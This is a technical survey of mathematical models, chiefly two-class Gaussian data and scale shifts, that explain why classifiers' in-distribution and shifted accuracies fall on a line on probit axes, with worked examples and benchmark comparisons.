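# Gaussian and random-feature models that explain linear trends between in-distribution and shifted accuracy

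## The observed trend and the concepts needed to model it

A machine-learning classifier learns from labeled examples, such as photographs labeled with the animal's name, and developers then test it on new examples. Statisticians treat the source of such examples as a probability distribution. The classifier's in-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right when they come from the same distribution as the training examples. Its shifted accuracy is the share it gets right, without retraining, when they come from a changed distribution, such as satellite images from later years or tissue slides from another hospital.

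Researchers who measured in-distribution and shifted accuracy for many models found that the pairs often lie close to a straight line. This linear trend is also called "accuracy on the line". A team that knows the line can estimate a new model's shifted accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy. General learning theory did not predict the trend, and since 2021 several groups have tried to derive it from mathematical models of data that are simple enough to solve.

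### One point per model

The standard description of the trend comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. Their experiments involved more than 3,000 models, which varied in architecture, optimization algorithm, random seed and amount of training data. They trained each model on samples from one distribution, then tested it on fresh data from that distribution and on shifted data. They plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. A model that lost no accuracy under the shift would lie on the diagonal. On many shifts, the points instead formed a narrow strip below the diagonal, with its own slope.

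Both axes of the plot use the probit scale. The probit transform is the inverse of Φ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (one that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below z. Such a variable falls below 0 half the time, so an accuracy of 50% becomes 0. Likewise, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The step from 50% to 84.1% therefore has the same length on the plot as the step from 84.1% to 97.7%, although the first covers 34 percentage points and the second fewer than 14.

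This stretching matters because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A straight line on ordinary axes can hold only over a limited range, whereas probit values run from minus infinity to plus infinity. Suppose that a shift multiplies every model's probit value by 0.7:

| ID accuracy | ID probit | Shifted probit | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 84.1% | 1 | 0.7 | 75.8% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 1.4 | 91.9% |

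The three models lie on a line of slope 0.7 on probit axes, but on a curve on ordinary axes. There, each extra point of ID accuracy comes with about 0.76 points of shifted accuracy between the first two models and about 1.2 between the last two. The logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, stretches the accuracy scale much as the probit does. The Gaussian theorem of Miller and colleagues gives one explanation of why a shift would multiply probit values.

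No transform can put every conceivable classifier on the line. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a good model with random guessing produces an exception. If coin flips replaced half of the answers from the last model in the table, on a task with two equally common classes, its ID accuracy would fall to 73.9% and its shifted accuracy to 71.0%, while the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 67.3%. The trend is thus a regularity among models that people actually train, and anyone deriving it has to specify which models the derivation covers.

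### Four observations from 2021, and what has become of them

Miller and colleagues listed four observations for their theory to explain. The first is that one trend spans many model families. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 is a later set that other researchers assembled by imitating the original procedure. For this pair, a single line fitted 1,060 models with an R² of 0.997, meaning that it accounted for 99.7% of the variation in shifted accuracy. The models ranged from modern neural networks to nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests. Changing a model's size or regularization, or stopping its training early, moved it along the line. The fit was nearly as tight for 162 satellite-image classifiers, with an R² of 0.984.

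Later work mostly supports this for models that share their training data. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that varies image nuisances gradually, again found that ID and shifted accuracy were correlated. Larger models lost less accuracy under its shifts, but their higher ID accuracy explained the difference. With ID accuracy held constant, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy within one family of vision transformers was negative, at −0.358. For language models, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses (a measure of prediction error) on different datasets across more than 6,000 training checkpoints. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, barely changed the curve relating one loss to another, and model size and optimizer settings had little or no effect. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly reports that,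 with the mix of pretraining data fixed, models of equal loss have similar capabilities on downstream tasks even when the architecture is randomized.

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) provides a counterexample from medical imaging. Internal test accuracy did not distinguish the architectures, but they performed differently on deduplicated external scans. MedSigLIP-448, the model that validation accuracy would have selected, generalized worst. The models differed in their pretraining, so this result does not contradict the 2021 finding for models that learn only from the ID data. It does show that a linear trend is of little help in choosing among models with almost equal ID accuracy.

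The second observation is that the trends are more precise on probit or logit axes than on ordinary ones. Researchers still use the probit fit as a baseline. They fit the line to a set of reference models and treat a new model's residual, its vertical distance from the line, as a sign of robustness beyond what its ID accuracy predicts. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) includes such a check but notes that its 24 reference models cover too narrow a range of ID accuracy to estimate the slope reliably (82.5% to 89.3%, or about 0.3 probit units). The probit scale is natural for accuracies but not for every measure of performance, and language-model researchers use other axes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues subtract from each loss the minimum that a model could reach with the given pretraining data, then fit a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

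The third observation is that more training data of the same kind moves a model up the line. Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the training set. Smaller subsets gave lower ID accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line as those trained on the full set. Data of a different kind can put a model on another line, but does not always do so. Models pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and then trained on CIFAR-10 stayed on the CIFAR-10 line. On photographs from wildlife cameras, ImageNet pretraining produced a separate line with an R² of 0.881, compared with 0.536 for models without it.

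This distinction between the amount of data and its source is clearer in the language-model results. The pretraining data affected the curve more than any other factor that Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile, a large text collection, shifted the curve slightly.

Fourth, some shifts show no trend, or show one only for some models. On Camelyon17, which tests tumor detection on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ID accuracy had shifted accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Adding independent Gaussian noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 test images also gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44. This result is a challenge for any theory of the trend because the noise is one of the simplest shifts to describe mathematically.

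Most of the newer evidence bears on this fourth point, and much of it concerns spurious correlations, in which a feature such as the background of a photograph predicts the label in the training data but misleads after the shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited leading benchmarks and found the linear trend in most of them. They regard this as a defect of the benchmarks, which are meant to test harmful changes in spurious correlations but, in their view, leave them out.

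Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched for subsets of the shifted test examples on which higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy. On chest X-rays, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the full shifted set and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the set. On PACS, which tests object recognition across artistic styles, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only about 250 of 3,929 images.

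The search selects for low correlations, so it is not surprising that it finds some. To guard against this, the group measured the final correlations on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the most frequently misclassified images gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. According to the abstract of the published version, the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of pooling unlike examples. A line that fits a whole test set may therefore not describe large parts of it.

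Researchers have also produced reversed trends deliberately. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) colored handwritten digits so that color partly predicted the label, then corrupted some of the labels. The test data had clean labels and a weaker link between color and label. With little label noise, ID and shifted accuracy rose together. With more noise, models with better ID accuracy did worse after the shift. They report a similar reversal on satellite images.

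The choice of metric also matters. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined accuracy on the group where the model does worst when the link between labels and data sources changes. ID performance on this metric predicted shifted performance poorly, while the strength of the shift predicted it well.

The first three observations have held up for models trained on data from the same source, and the list of exceptions under the fourth has grown.

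### Why the older bounds do not give a line

The classical theory of learning across distributions, known as domain adaptation, limits how far the two accuracies can differ. The simplest version uses the total variation distance d(D, D′), which is the largest gap between the probabilities that distributions D and D′ give to the same event. "The classifier f answers correctly" is one such event, so it follows at once that

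|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′).

Suppose the distance is 0.15. A model with 90% ID accuracy then has a shifted accuracy between 75% and 100%, and a model with 80% has one between 65% and 95%, so the better model could end up at 78% and the worse one at 90%. In the scatter plot, the bound allows models to lie anywhere in a band around the diagonal. The band becomes narrow only when the distance is close to zero, and it then closes on the diagonal itself, so no distance produces the narrow strip below the diagonal where the models lie. More refined bounds, beginning with work by Ben-David and colleagues in 2006, use distances that take account of the available classifiers. Miller and colleagues observe that these bounds have the same limitation, because they make shifted accuracy predictable only by constraining it to equal ID accuracy.

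The bounds are loose because they must cover every classifier under consideration, including one that fails on exactly the examples that the shift makes common. Deriving a line requires further assumptions about the data, the shift or the models. Recht and colleagues (2019) explain the trend by assuming that the shifted test set contains more of the images that are hard for all models. Mania and Sra (2020) assume that models make similar errors, so that a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong, and that the shift barely changes how often this happens. The Gaussian and random-feature models instead rely on assumptions about the distribution of the inputs.

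### Terms for the derivations

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) defines a covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the distribution of the labels given the inputs unchanged. If a wildlife camera moves from grassland to forest, deer may become rarer and the light dimmer, but a picture of a deer still has the label "deer". Some shifts also change the distribution of the labels given the inputs. For example, when two classes form overlapping clouds of points and the clouds move, the same input can become more or less likely to belong to the first class.

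The covariance of inputs with d coordinates is a d × d matrix that describes how the inputs spread out. The diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and each remaining entry measures how two coordinates vary together. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.6, they tend to rise and fall together, so the points form an elongated cloud. Along the direction in which both rise equally, the variance is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and along the perpendicular direction it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. These two directions are the principal directions of the cloud, and the variances along them are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. If all eigenvalues are equal, the cloud is round and the data is called isotropic. A shift can change the eigenvalues, the directions or both. For example, it may add variance along a direction in which the training data hardly varied, so a model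 could learn little about that direction from the training data.

A model is overparameterized when it has more adjustable weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one the model ends up with. This is easy to study in the random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only the N weights of the second layer are fitted to the n training examples. Its overparameterization ratio is N/n, so 2,000 random features and 1,000 examples give a ratio of 2.

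The errors of such models can be computed in the proportional limit, where the number of input coordinates d, the number of examples n and the model width N all grow together, with the ratios φ = d/n and ψ = d/N fixed. If d is 500, n is 1,000 and N is 2,000, then φ is 0.5, ψ is 0.25 and the overparameterization ratio φ/ψ is 2. Textbook statistics usually keeps d fixed as n grows, so estimation noise disappears and overparameterization never arises. In the proportional limit, the noise from having limited data per weight remains, but the differences between random draws of the data vanish. Under suitable assumptions on the data, ID error and shifted error each converge to a fixed value that depends on φ and ψ, the covariances, the label noise and the strength of any penalty on large weights. A model of a given width then has an exact position in the scatter plot, and varying N traces a curve.

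## 2021: Two Gaussian classes give a line on probit axes

Miller and colleagues followed their experiments with a theorem about a simple data model, which they did not present as a description of real photographs. The model has two classes, each a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. The distribution shift moves the class means and changes the spread.

### The two classes and the shift

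The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the input x is a list of d numbers that follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. The two classes are therefore centered at μ and −μ, each at distance ‖μ‖ from the origin. The noise level σ measures how widely the points scatter around their class's center.

After the shift, the data has the same form with a new mean and a new noise level:

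μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers, and Δ is a unit vector in a uniformly random direction. The factor α scales the class mean, γ scales the noise, and β sets how far the class mean moves along Δ. Because the class distributions move, this is generally not a covariate shift.

### The accuracy of a linear classifier

A linear classifier has a weight vector θ and answers +1 when θ·x is positive and −1 otherwise. It has no constant term, so its decision boundary passes through the origin, the midpoint between the two class means.

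1. The answer is correct when y(θ·x) is positive.
2. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal. For both classes, y(θ·x) has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖.
3. A normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s is positive with probability Φ(m/s).

The ID accuracy is therefore

acc_D(θ) = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) ).

The probit transform inverts Φ and leaves the ratio in the brackets, which equals ‖μ‖/σ times the cosine of the angle between θ and μ. The signal-to-noise ratio ‖μ‖/σ depends only on the data, so the classifier affects its accuracy only through the angle. If ‖μ‖/σ is 2, a classifier that points along μ has a probit value of 2 and an accuracy of 97.7%. One that is 60 degrees off has a probit value of 1 and an accuracy of 84.1%, and one at a right angle to μ is at chance.

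For the shifted data, the same formula applies with μ′ and γσ in place of μ and σ:

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) = (α/γ) · θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖) + (β/(γσ)) · θ·Δ/‖θ‖.

The first term on the right is α/γ times the ID probit value. Subtracting it from both sides gives the model's residual from a line of slope α/γ:

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) = (β/(γσ)) · θ·Δ/‖θ‖.

The slope measures how the shift changes the signal-to-noise ratio along the old class mean. It does not contain θ, so it depends only on the shift. Whether the models lie close to the line depends on the right-hand side.

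### Why the residual is small in high dimension

The quantity θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is the cosine of the angle between the classifier and the random direction. If we rotate the axes so that θ points along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of Δ. The squares of Δ's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d. With 100 dimensions it is about 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees. With 100,000 dimensions it is about 0.003, and the angle is within a fifth of a degree of a right angle.

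A standard inequality for random points on a sphere makes this precise. The probability that the first coordinate exceeds z in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−dz²/2). Setting this expression equal to a small number δ and solving for z gives Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ))| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

The probability is over the draw of Δ, and the theorem requires θ to be independent of that draw. Any procedure that trains only on ID data meets this requirement, whatever its loss function, penalty or training set size, so the theorem covers many ways of training a linear classifier. The proof fails if someone chooses Δ after seeing the classifier. It also relies on both Gaussians staying spherical under the shift.

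A scatter plot contains many models, all evaluated under the same Δ. Miller and colleagues make the bound hold for N classifiers at once by replacing 2/δ with 2N/δ. The bound grows slowly with N because N appears inside a logarithm and a square root.

### A numerical example

Suppose the shift scales the class mean by α = 0.7 and leaves the noise unchanged, so γ = 1 and the slope is 0.7. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, so the shifted accuracy on the line is Φ(0.90), or about 81.5%.

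The size of the possible error depends on β, σ and d. Miller and colleagues used β = 0.5, a class mean of length 1 and σ = 10^(−1.5), or about 0.032, in their simulation. The factor β/(γσ) is then about 16. For this classifier, the theorem gives the following values at two dimensions:

| | d = 1,000 | d = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical residual (probit units) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Bound that holds with 95% probability | 1.36 | 0.14 |
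| Shifted accuracy within the bound | 32% to 99% | 78% to 85% |

The bound is almost useless at d = 1,000 but informative at d = 100,000. "High dimension" here means that √d is large compared with β/(γσ), so the d required depends on those parameters. When the bound covers 100 classifiers at once, it rises only from 0.14 to 0.20 at d = 100,000.

These values describe a substantial shift, because Δ is nearly perpendicular to μ and the new class mean points about 36 degrees away from the old one. A classifier trained on the shifted data would use the new direction. The added part βΔ hardly affects the existing classifiers, because none of them has learned anything about it. They lose accuracy because the part of the class mean they use has shrunk to 70% of its original size.

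### What moves a model along the line

Theorem 1 takes θ as given. A simple training rule shows how the amount of data determines a model's place on the line. Let θ be the average of yx over n training examples. This average equals μ plus noise, and the squared length of the noise is about σ²d/n. The noise is nearly perpendicular to μ, so it turns θ away from μ, and the ID probit value is approximately

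(‖μ‖/σ) / √(1 + σ²d/(n‖μ‖²)).

With d = 1,000 and a signal-to-noise ratio ‖μ‖/σ of √10, or about 3.16, the expression becomes 3.16/√(1 + 100/n). The ID accuracy is 93.6% with 30 examples and 98.7% with 100. Under a shift with slope 0.7 and β = 0, the shifted accuracies are 85.6% and 94.1%. The additional examples turn θ toward μ, which moves the model up along the line. A ridge penalty or a different loss function can also affect accuracy only through the direction of θ, so the theorem reproduces the observation that changing hyperparameters or the amount of ID data moves models along the trend.

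### The simulation

Miller and colleagues simulated this setting with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and a random unit vector as the class mean. They trained two kinds of linear classifier, logistic regression and ridge regression, with varying penalty strengths. They also trained two kinds of nonlinear classifier, nearest neighbors and random forests. The nearest-neighbor classifiers copy the label of the closest training example or take a vote among the closest three, and the random forests have 3, 30 or 100 decision trees. They call the random forests "random features" in the figure caption, but "random forests" in the main text and the appendix on the simulation.

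To get models of different quality, they used 30 to 100 training examples and kept only the first 50 to 3,000 coordinates of each input. Discarding the other coordinates removes most of the signal, so with 50 of the 100,000 coordinates, even the best possible classifier would be right only about 76% of the time.

The linear classifiers fell close to the predicted line of slope 0.7. This is a limited test because Miller and colleagues computed these accuracies from the formulas used in their proof. Nearest neighbors and random forests also followed the line, which is more informative because the theorem does not cover them. Miller and colleagues suggest that a similar analysis might apply to nonlinear models if their decision boundaries become nearly linear in this setting, but they do not prove it.

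### The line passes through chance

The predicted line has an intercept of zero. A probit value of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy, so a classifier with 50% accuracy before the shift also has about 50% accuracy after it. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, make the same point about their version of this setting, where random classifiers average 50% accuracy on both distributions and the slope alone therefore defines the line.

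The line passes through the origin because of a symmetry. Reversing the sign of θ reverses every answer, so an accuracy of 90% becomes 10% and a probit value of 1.28 becomes −1.28. The same happens on the shifted data. Each linear classifier's point in the scatter plot therefore has a counterpart with both coordinates negated, and a single line can contain both points only if it passes through the origin. The models in a real scatter plot need not have this symmetry, because researchers do not deliberately train classifiers to be wrong.

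Because the line has no intercept, the model cannot represent a shift that lowers the accuracy of every better-than-chance classifier while the slope α/γ is 1 or more. If the slope is below 1, all these classifiers lose accuracy, apart from the small residual. If it equals 1, their accuracy stays the same. A slope above 1 requires the class mean to grow more than the noise, which makes the shifted data easier, so they all gain accuracy.

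This restriction applies only to probit axes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures. On ordinary axes they found slopes of 1.69 and 1.11 respectively, although every model did worse on the new images. Slopes above 1 on ordinary axes do not by themselves contradict the theorem, since a line with slope 0.7 on probit axes becomes a curve on ordinary axes, and parts of that curve have slopes above 1.

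### Slopes and intercepts on real benchmarks

For comparison, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports the slopes and intercepts of lines fitted to probit values for several image benchmarks. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are new test sets from Recht and colleagues, and the fog and snow sets are CIFAR-10 test images with artificial weather. All five fits in the table below have an R² of at least 0.97.

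These tasks have more than two classes, so chance accuracy is below 50%. A model that guesses among ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time, which is −1.28 on the probit scale. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, chance is 0.1%, or −3.09. If a line of slope s passes through the point where both accuracies are at chance, its intercept is (1 − s) times the probit value of chance. The last column gives this intercept.

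| Shifted test set | Fitted slope | Fitted intercept | Intercept of a line through chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | −0.202 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | −0.297 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | −0.213 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | −0.305 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | −0.167 |

All the fitted slopes are below 1, as the theorem requires when the shifted data is harder. All the fitted intercepts are negative, whereas the theorem gives zero. On the four CIFAR-10 shifts, the intercept is within 0.02 of the value for a line through ten-class chance accuracy, which is compatible with the trend starting at chance, although the theorem covers only two classes.

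ImageNetV2 does not fit this pattern. For a model with 80% ID accuracy, the fitted line predicts 68.7% shifted accuracy. With the same slope, a line through chance predicts 73.5%, and a line with no intercept predicts 78.7%. Most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 thus comes from the intercept, which the Gaussian model lacks.

Recht and colleagues highlight seven CIFAR-10 models, with accuracies from 85.6% to 98.4% on the original test set. Converted to probit values, all seven accuracies fall by nearly the same amount on the new images, between 0.42 and 0.47. A nearly constant drop means a slope close to 1 and an intercept of about −0.45, but under Theorem 1 a slope of 1 would mean no drop.

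The slope of 0.842 in the table comes from a larger collection of models. That line predicts 94.4% accuracy on the new images for the best of the seven models and 75.1% for the worst, while their measured accuracies are 95.5% and 73.1%. With only 2,000 new images, both differences are about as large as the margin of error, so the results for these seven models don't establish that the true slope is 1.

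A second case comes from question answering. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested more than 100 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on new questions about Amazon product reviews. They measured F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with a reference answer. The average score was 17.4 points lower on the Amazon questions. One of the weaker models fell from 77.2 to 56.2 and one of the strongest from 94.9 to 85.7. In probit units these drops are 0.59 and 0.57, so the line through the two models has a slope of 1.02 and an intercept of about −0.61. Under the theorem, a slope above 1 would mean that the Amazon questions were easier, but the models scored lower on them. This is not a strict counterexample, because F1 is not accuracy on a two-class problem, but the Gaussian model cannot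 describe such a pattern.

### An earlier model with an intercept

Recht and colleagues had already proposed a model that allows an intercept. Each image has a difficulty τ, and in a given test set the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Each classifier has a single number for its skill k and labels an image correctly with probability Φ(k − τ). Averaging over the images gives an accuracy of

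Φ( (k − m) / √(s² + 1) ).

For two test sets with difficulties (m₁, s₁) and (m₂, s₂), eliminating k gives a line on probit axes with

slope = √(s₁² + 1) / √(s₂² + 1) and intercept = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₂² + 1).

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the slope is 1 and the intercept is negative. The seven CIFAR-10 models and the two question-answering models show this pattern.

The difficulty model fits better, but it assumes that one number describes everything relevant about a classifier and that all classifiers find the same images hard. Most of the result follows directly from these assumptions. Recht and colleagues themselves caution against treating the model as the true explanation, and Miller and colleagues object that it is unclear what difficulty corresponds to in real images. In the Gaussian model, the line follows from a stated distribution of inputs, so one can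 change that distribution and calculate when the line disappears, which the difficulty model does not allow.

Miller and colleagues expected real lines to miss the origin. They conjecture that for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a slope and an offset on the probit scale predict shifted accuracy to within one percentage point. The conjecture covers models trained in the standard way, by minimizing error on ID data. Their theorem explains the slope but not the offset.

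A good probit fit is also weak evidence for either model. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) assume that classifiers make similar errors. They conclude that trends that look linear on probit axes arise under more general conditions than the difficulty model, and that the quality of the fit may be partly a coincidence.

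## Which shifts give every linear classifier the same slope

Theorem 1 assumes that the points of each class scatter equally in every direction. Photographs do not fit this assumption because neighboring pixels tend to be similarly bright, which makes photographs vary much more in overall brightness than in fine detail. A small change extends the accuracy formula to such data, and the new formula determines exactly which shifts put every linear classifier on one line.

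### Scale shifts give an exact line

Suppose that each class has an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ instead of variance σ² in every direction. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the quantity y(θ·x) is still normal with mean θ·μ. Its variance is now θᵀΣθ, the sum of θᵢθⱼΣᵢⱼ over all pairs of coordinates i and j. The ID probit value is therefore

Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) = θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ).

A scale shift replaces μ with αμ and Σ with γ²Σ, so the noise grows by the factor γ in every direction. Substituting gives

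Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) = α θ·μ / (γ√(θᵀΣθ)) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)).

This equation has no residual, and Baek and colleagues start their 2025 theory from it. It holds in two dimensions as well as in 100,000, and for any θ, even one trained on the shifted data. The slope α/γ depends only on the shift.

The converse also holds. If all linear classifiers lie on one line with positive slope, the shift must be a scale shift:

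1. By the same sign symmetry as under Theorem 1, the line passes through the origin. A classifier at a right angle to μ has an ID probit value of 0, so its shifted value must also be 0, which means that it is at a right angle to μ′ too. This can be true of every such classifier only if μ′ is a multiple αμ of the old mean.
2. The ratio of the shifted to the ID probit value is then α√(θᵀΣθ / θᵀΣ′θ). For this ratio to be the same for every θ, the shift must multiply the variance by the same factor in every direction.
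3. The variances in all directions determine a covariance matrix, so Σ′ = γ²Σ.

### What happens when the covariance changes shape

A two-dimensional example shows how classifiers can fail to fall on one line. Let μ = (1, 2), and let the two coordinates be independent with variances 1 and 4. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a probit value of 1/√1 = 1, and one that uses only the second has 2/√4 = 1, so both have an ID accuracy of 84.1%.

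Adding independent noise of variance 3 to each coordinate raises the variances to 4 and 7. The probit values become 1/√4 = 0.5 and 2/√7 = 0.76, so the two classifiers no longer have equal accuracy. If the shift instead multiplies both variances by 4, they become 4 and 16, and both probit values fall to 0.5. The table adds two classifiers that use both coordinates.

| Weights θ | ID accuracy | After adding variance 3 | After multiplying Σ by 4 |
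|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 84.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| (0, 1) | 84.1% | 77.5% | 69.1% |
| (1, 1/2), the best for the ID data | 92.1% | 79.8% | 76.0% |
| (1, 8/7), the best after adding noise | 90.6% | 81.8% | 74.5% |

The classifiers keep the same accuracy ranking under the scale shift, but the one with the best in-distribution accuracy is no longer the most accurate under the added noise.

The slope varies because classifiers can differ in v = θᵀΣθ/‖θ‖², the variance of a class along the classifier's own direction. Noise of variance s² in every coordinate raises this variance to v + s², which multiplies the classifier's probit value by √(v/(v + s²)). This factor acts as the slope. In the example, it ranges from 0.5 for a classifier along the first coordinate to 0.76 for one along the second. The points of all better-than-chance classifiers therefore fill a wedge between two lines through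 the origin. The wedge reduces to a single line only if v is the same in every direction, which is the spherical case of Theorem 1.

### When the class mean moves in a new direction

The linear relation is exact for scale shifts, but Theorem 1 also allows the class mean to move by βΔ in a random direction, and the relation then holds only approximately and in high dimension. With a general Σ, the residual is (β/γ) · θ·Δ/√(θᵀΣθ), typically of size β/(γ√(dv)). Even when d is large, a classifier that relies on directions of very low variance has a small v and can land far from the line. The classifier must also be independent of Δ, and Miller and colleagues describe two ways this condition fails.

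The linear trend can break if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses Δ, which may be any vector of length at most 1. Miller and colleagues simulated this with the spherical data of Theorem 1 by picking one trained classifier and moving the class mean against it, with Δ = −0.03 θ/‖θ‖. Since β/(γσ) is about 16, the targeted classifier falls 0.47 probit units below the line, more than nine times the typical residual for a random Δ of length 1. If its ID accuracy is 90%, its shifted accuracy is 66% instead of 81.5%. Other classifiers deviate from the line in proportion to the cosine of their angle with the targeted one, so the points scatter.

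Miller and colleagues equate this shift with a Gaussian model of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. The model comes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In this model, a single training example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy, but high accuracy under attack requires significantly more examples.

An attacker can also tailor the perturbation to each classifier. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives the worst perturbations for a linear classifier. If the attacker may move an input by a Euclidean distance ε, the worst perturbation is along θ. If the limit is instead ε per coordinate, the sign of each weight determines the worst direction for that coordinate. Either perturbation is the same for all inputs of a class, so the attack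 shifts the class mean.

With spherical noise, the Euclidean attack lowers every classifier's probit value by ε/σ, so the points still lie on a line with slope 1 and a negative intercept. The coordinate-wise attack instead lowers it by ε(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|)/(σ‖θ‖). That is ε/σ for a classifier that uses one coordinate and √d times as much for one that weights all coordinates equally. Classifiers with the same ID accuracy can therefore differ widely in accuracy under attack, even at the same ε. Image classifiers show this pattern. Miller and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist coordinate-wise attacks, which have 91% ordinary accuracy and about 65% under attack, while networks without such training reach only 0% to 10% under attack.

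Independence also fails when the training data contains information about Δ, as pretraining data may. To simulate this, Miller and colleagues gave logistic regression models 0, 50 or 100 extra examples from a third distribution. Its class mean was the shifted mean μ′ plus another random vector, and its noise was √2 times as large. The extra examples turned the classifiers slightly toward Δ, which improved their shifted accuracy and reduced their ID accuracy. A cosine of only 0.03 between θ and Δ puts a model 0.47 probit units above the line. For each amount of extra data, the models fell roughly on a separate line, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

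This resembles the separate line that pretrained models form on wildlife photographs, but the Gaussian model does not predict which pretraining data will have such an effect. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet helps when the cameras change because it contains more varied camera angles than the wildlife training set. Satellite images are all taken from directly overhead, so that variety would be of little use there, and pretrained models did stay on the original line for satellite images. Miller and colleagues also found that ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without any training on it formed a different trend, closer to the diagonal, whereas fine-tuned models stayed on the ordinary line.

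### Added noise and the ridge penalty

The remaining departure that Miller and colleagues describe is the change of shape in the two-dimensional example, where the shift adds equal noise to every coordinate of data with unequal variances. Here the ridge penalty makes models more robust. Ridge regression minimizes the average of (y − θ·x)² plus a constant times ‖θ‖². Adding independent noise of variance 3 to each coordinate of x raises the average squared error by exactly 3‖θ‖². With unlimited data, ridge regression with a penalty constant of 3 on the clean inputs therefore finds the same weights as ordinary regression on the noisy inputs. In the example, these weights point along (1, 8/7), the last row of the table. The penalty lowers ID accuracy by 1.5 points and raises shifted accuracy by 2 points.

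Miller and colleagues simulated a more extreme case with 500 coordinates, of which 490 had variance 1/2 and ten had variance 1/200. The class mean was a random unit vector. The ten low-variance coordinates contain about 2% of the mean's squared length, but their noise is so low that they supply about two thirds of the squared signal-to-noise ratio. A classifier that maximizes ID accuracy therefore gives these coordinates very large weights, and even moderate added noise overwhelms their signal.

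The formula gives the size of the effect. The table below compares the classifier with the best ID accuracy to the one a very strong ridge penalty would produce, which points along μ. The comparison assumes unlimited training data and a class mean spread evenly over the coordinates. The appendix of Miller and colleagues gives the added variance as 1/8 in one place and about 0.49 in another, so the table covers both values.

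| Classifier | ID accuracy | Shifted, added variance 1/8 | Shifted, added variance 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the ID data | 99.3% | 71.8% | 61.7% |
| Very strong ridge penalty | 92.3% | 89.9% | 84.4% |

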